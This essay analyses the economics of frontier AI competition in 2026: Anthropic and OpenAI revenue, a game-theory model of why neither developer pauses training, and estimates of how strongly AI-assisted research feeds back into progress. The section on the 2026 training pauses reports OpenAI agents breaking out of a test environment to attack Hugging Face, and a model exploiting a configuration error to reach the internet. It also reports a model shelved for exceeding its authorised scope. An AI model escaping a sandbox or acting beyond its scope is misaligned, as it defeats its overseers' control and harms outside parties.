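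Price seems to matter little there. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But this compares different models, and better ones usually cost more. Fradkin points out that researchers would need to observe price changes on the same model to learn how customers respond to price.

Some demand for old models lasts for years. Customers were still using GPT-4 on OpenRouter in 2025 despite its price, but they spent less than 1% as much on it as on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Usage can also fall because the developer retires a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained.

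Large businesses may be slower to switch developers. PitchBook argues that switching costs outlast benchmark leads, because companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. More than half of the customers that spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year now use both its platform for developers and one of its own apps, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express. Those ties make it harder to leave, but Muppidi and Hirsch report that many of Anthropic's customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. They also report that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

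### Two companies change places

In 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic had periods when their models were less competitive. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the first two quarters difficult and said that people discussing coding tools hardly mentioned the company. OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic, but its revenue kept growing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives figures that imply revenue of about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, almost twice that of three quarters earlier.

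Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown to models that users disliked (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), concerns about how Anthropic retains data from Fable users, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that customers' AI use drops seasonally in the third quarter.

The slowdown was sharper than the quarterly figures show. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion equals about $68 billion a year, and annualised revenue was $71 billion at the end of September, going by the figures in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If annualised revenue rose steadily during the quarter, it started at about $65 billion and grew by only 10% in three months, so most of the 47% came from growth before July. Annualised revenue then rose by 14% in October alone, after Anthropic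 released Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

OpenAI's revenue grew fast while Anthropic's was nearly flat. Astra can't explain much of the difference because it only began rolling out on 3 September. Brockman credited the improvement to GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, both of which OpenAI launched on 9 July. He said annualised revenue rose by 70% over the quarter and that the business segment doubled.

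Reported figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue around the end of September range from about $50 billion to $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that the company told investors it was about $50 billion. TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates $55 billion on 2 October. The investor figure fits the other numbers best. Growth of 70% to $50 billion means that annualised revenue was about $29 billion at the start of the quarter. Steady growth from there would bring in a little under $10 billion over three months, which is what OpenAI reported. The same growth rate ending at $70 billion would have brought in almost $14 billion.

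TickerTrends also estimates that annualised revenue rose by 24% from 27 August to 2 October. At the quarter's average pace, it would have risen by 23% in that time, so Astra's launch didn't visibly speed up growth. TickerTrends estimates that revenue rose by only 1.9% over the next eight weeks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
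| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth in annualised revenue during the third quarter | About 10%, if steady | 70% |
| Growth in annualised revenue afterwards | 14% in October | 1.9% from 2 October to 25 November |

The table supports the idea that new business goes to whichever company has recently released the better product, and that it can shift to a competitor within weeks. But the bottom right-hand figure is weak evidence, because TickerTrends sells its tracking data and its post doesn't explain how it arrives at the estimates. The two companies also calculate revenue differently.

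Seasonality alone can't explain why Anthropic slowed, since OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the same months. Price is harder to rule out, because The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts as well as new models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra in October at half the price of two of its other models. A price cut can win customers while temporarily holding down revenue. Anthropic said it didn't have enough compute to meet demand, so extra capacity could explain some of its October growth.

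Neither case shows what happens to a developer that stops training models for good. Both companies kept training, and their customers could expect a better model within months. A customer who puts up with a weak model for a quarter might leave if no successor were coming.

### The 2026 training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some internal use of its frontier models and later said that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer,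 until 28 August.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed.

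OpenAI kept serving its existing models during both pauses, and its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the quarter that contained them. This is weak evidence about whether a developer can stop training without harming its business. The pauses lasted 25 days in total, and at 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gains about one point in that time, which is well within the measurement error of a single score. Customers also don't notice a gap in training until a release is late or disappointing.

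A withheld release is a better test. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If TickerTrends is right, OpenAI's growth stalled in the same weeks. The missing release may have contributed, but so may Opus 5.5, which had just come out, and the cheaper model OpenAI was also selling. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it went without a new flagship only briefly.

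### Why neither side wants to stop first

Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 10 from their current models. A new model costs 6 to train and brings in 2 of entirely new business. It also takes 7 from the other developer, unless that developer trains a new model too. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B holds | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| A trains | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

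If B holds, A earns 13 by training and 10 by holding. If B trains, A earns 6 by training and 3 by holding. Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by training, and the same is true of B. So both train and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had held.

Let c be the cost of the new model, n the new business it attracts and s the business it takes from a rival. Each developer gains by training if c is less than n + s, but both prefer a joint halt if c is greater than n. The race is a trap only when both conditions hold, which means c is between n and n + s.

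Fradkin's case studies suggest that n can be large and s small. If n is 8 in the example, both developers earn 12 when they both train, more than they would earn by holding. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so its managers could reasonably see training as profitable in itself. A joint slowdown may therefore not appeal to either developer on purely commercial grounds.

Now suppose each new model also imposes an expected harm of 2 on both developers, for example through a security breach or an accident that brings harsh regulation. With n at 8, each developer earns 8 if both train and 10 if both hold. But a developer that holds while the other trains earns only 1, so each still trains.

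This is close to Anthropic's position. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept the evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI.

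The payoff table predicts this split between the two commitments. Using outside evaluators costs little and doesn't send customers to a rival, whereas slowing down alone could be very expensive. But a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of Anthropic as long as another developer refuses, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic would give up.

Several powerful people have refused to support an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that one wasn't necessary, citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company will sometimes delay one release on its own, which does it much less harm than falling behind for good.

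Two developers can escape the trap if they face the same choice repeatedly. In the first table, a developer that breaks an agreement to hold gains 3 once, then loses 4 in every later period if the other responds by training permanently. Keeping the agreement is better for it as long as it values a dollar of next period's profit at 43 cents or more today. This works only if each developer can tell whether the other is training, which embedded evaluators could report.

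The agreement would also have to include more than two companies. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens in Aubakirova and colleagues' data, and in some weeks Chinese open-weight models alone handled nearly 30%. If their developers kept training while Anthropic and OpenAI held back, customers could switch to those developers' models.

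## Whether AI-assisted research will bend the curve further

Anthropic claims that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI. This claim relies on a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even when a developer adds no staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate that the loop isn't yet strong enough to produce one, though it seems to be getting stronger.

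### When each improvement pays for the next

Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. So the outcome depends on whether a better model adds more research output than the next improvement requires.

Suppose a developer starts at the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, or one every 26 days, and keeps its staff and chips constant. Each point takes 15% more research than the one before. If each point raises research output by 9%, the next one takes 5.5% longer (1.15/1.09 = 1.055). If it raises output by 21%, the next one takes 5% less time.

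| | Output rises 9% per point | 15% per point | 21% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 14 points | 17 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Next 14 points | 37 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Next 14 points | 78 months | 12 months | 2 months |

In the left-hand column, progress slows even though AI helps with every step. The right-hand column shows a hockey stick in the strict sense, with hyperbolic growth that would become infinite after about 17 months.

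*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they die away. The number can pass 1 well before the bend in the curve is visible. After six months, the developer in the right-hand column has gained about 8.4 points instead of 7, and that difference is well within the error of a single score.

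Limited compute is one of the most likely reasons such a curve would break down. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with six days of work by people and agents and four days of experiments on scarce chips. Each ECI point makes the work 50% faster but doesn't speed up the experiments. The first point cuts the project to eight days, which raises output by 25%. The second raises output by 20%, the third by 15% and the fourth by 11%. If each point still requires 15% more research than the last, the acceleration ends after about three points. However fast the agents become, the project will take at least four days unless the developer buys more chips or finds a way to learn from smaller experiments.

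Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends like this a growth spurt. They describe another kind, in which AI improves only some of the methods that training depends on. For example, if the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI research can at most double that code's efficiency.

### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

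return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency

Progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that efficiency and inputs both tripled each year, which makes this number 1. The third is about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth about 15 points. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate on its own.

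Nobody has measured that middle number directly, so they make a rough estimate from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

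Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only 4% per point. People's work is also only part of research. If it made up a third of research effort and experiments made up most of the rest, a fourfold gain in that work would raise total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

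The 15% threshold is less certain than it seems because it is based on the lowest of the main estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Higher estimates give a much lower threshold. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to estimates from the section on scaling laws.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 9.4% |
| 10 times | 7.3% |

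If the yearly gain were tenfold, the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. I therefore read the finding as "probably not yet", mainly because the 9% estimate is generous. Two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

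A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6. Each point that comes from extra staff or chips eventually leads to another 0.6 of a point through better research, which leads to a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points including the first. In the long run, the developer would progress 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback, but at a steady rate, so a chart of its progress would bend once and then follow a straight line.

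METR's study of Anthropic is consistent with such a loop. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to using AI in research, and concluded that growth in compute didn't explain it. In the model above, a loop strength of about 0.4 would produce that much extra speed. METR considers the 80% figure highly uncertain.

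### What the companies count as automated

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much research their models do, but in different units.

| Measure | Latest value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Work that AI mostly completes from a broad instruction while a person supervises |
| Research on which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% in August | Also includes large portions of tasks done under close direction |
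| Agent work at OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | Total running time, in 8-hour days |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Reached by September, by OpenAI's own measurements | Well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days |

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), with "leads" at AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

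None of these figures measures how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 35% faster. The actual gain could be higher because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower because people have to check what it did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became Anthropic's bottleneck once Claude was producing more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the gain for the whole.

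eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can spend eight hours on an approach that a good researcher would have dropped after one. OpenAI reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. It expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

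Ramez Naam points out that agents inside OpenAI have improved more slowly than METR's chart predicted, which also matters for AI-assisted research. A researcher gains little from an agent that usually fails on long tasks or whose work takes hours to check. If reliability on real research grows more slowly than test scores, each ECI point adds less research output than the scores suggest.

OpenAI also provided some unintended evidence that chips are scarce. On 7 August, it restricted where researchers could run its Astra model. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI tracked, Astra-class models used 59% less compute the following week, but other models used 17% more, which offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips. When so many experiments are already waiting, an agent that proposes another adds less to research progress than its working hours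 imply.

### Easy improvements and new ideas

Agents may also use up the improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low fruit. A developer that keeps using the same agent on the same problem should expect smaller gains each time. A better model can find improvements that the earlier one couldn't, so the gains would come in bursts after new models arrive.

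An experiment by METR gives some idea of how difficult an improvement agents could find this spring. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% speed-up, and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the highly optimised code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. They made only small contributions. This was a hard starting point because people had already found most of the easy gains, but the same is probably true of a frontier developer's own code.

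Gary Marcus goes further, arguing in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI will need new ideas. The evidence on ideas is more mixed than he suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. That is some sign of judgement, although choosing the next step in an existing project is much easier than inventing the transformer.

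The loop could also accelerate without customers noticing much. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that the rest of the economy uses. The loop only requires improvement in the narrow ones, which are mostly coding and other tasks with answers that a program can check. Scores on benchmarks full of such tasks could start rising much faster while a model's value to a hospital or a law firm rose at the old rate. The index behind METR's estimate for Anthropic may be biased toward such tasks.

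### If the inputs slow down

So far, developers have kept progress steady by increasing their inputs very quickly. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds about 7 ECI points a year, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds about 10 more. The total of about 17 points is close to the frontier's actual gain of 14, given how rough the model is.

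Neither input can grow like that indefinitely. Power and capital may run short, and local opposition has already stopped some data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Toby Ord argues that cheap increases in reinforcement learning are running out, which would be another limit.

If training compute and research inputs each only doubled every year, the same formula would give 9 points of progress a year instead of 17. A feedback loop with a strength of about 0.5 would make up the difference, which is slightly stronger than the 0.4 that METR's estimate for Anthropic implies. A strong loop could therefore roughly cancel out a severe slowdown in compute growth, and the public trend line would stay straight.

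But the loop might weaken just when it was needed. Agents run on the same chips as everything else, and some methods only help much at large scale, as the transformer's history suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence on compute with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect on C until the developer gets more compute.

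Revenue can also strengthen the loop. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which are used to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration because they expect it to work more slowly, but they consider it obvious that it already happens within AI companies. A developer that stops training may still earn money from its existing model, but it no longer uses that money to build a better one.

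### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts about AI-assisted research conflict less than they appear to, because they are about different events. In this table, "superforecasters" are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance or date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR pilot study, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 | Survey median |
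| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8% by 2029 | Survey median |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal judgement |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | Company target |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Clark's 60% is compatible with the superforecasters' 8% because an AI system could do all of the research and still make slower progress each year, as in the left-hand column of the first table. Progress could also accelerate substantially before AI research is fully automated. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objects that the company overlooked this possibility.

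Anthropic has described three possible futures without giving odds. AI progress could stall, efficiency gains could compound while people stay in charge, or models could become fully self-improving. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, and that it places itself on the second path. The lack of flattening is weak evidence against a stall, because the early part of an S-curve doesn't flatten either.

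It is early to judge most of these forecasts. In October 2025, OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says it did. But OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result itself, so its claim is only weak evidence that it will meet its 2028 target.

The superforecasters' 8% now looks somewhat low. On a scale where each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, tripling the growth rate of effective compute would triple the yearly gain. METR's range for Anthropic already reaches three times the old pace, though Anthropic is only one company.

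Todd judged in the spring that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. For the frontier as a whole, his judgment remained correct at least until September. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, which has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. The ECI record has since kept rising at least as fast as before, but the limit he described depends on the size of training budgets, which the American developers no longer disclose.

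The companies could narrow these ranges considerably without revealing how they train their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on spending on agents.
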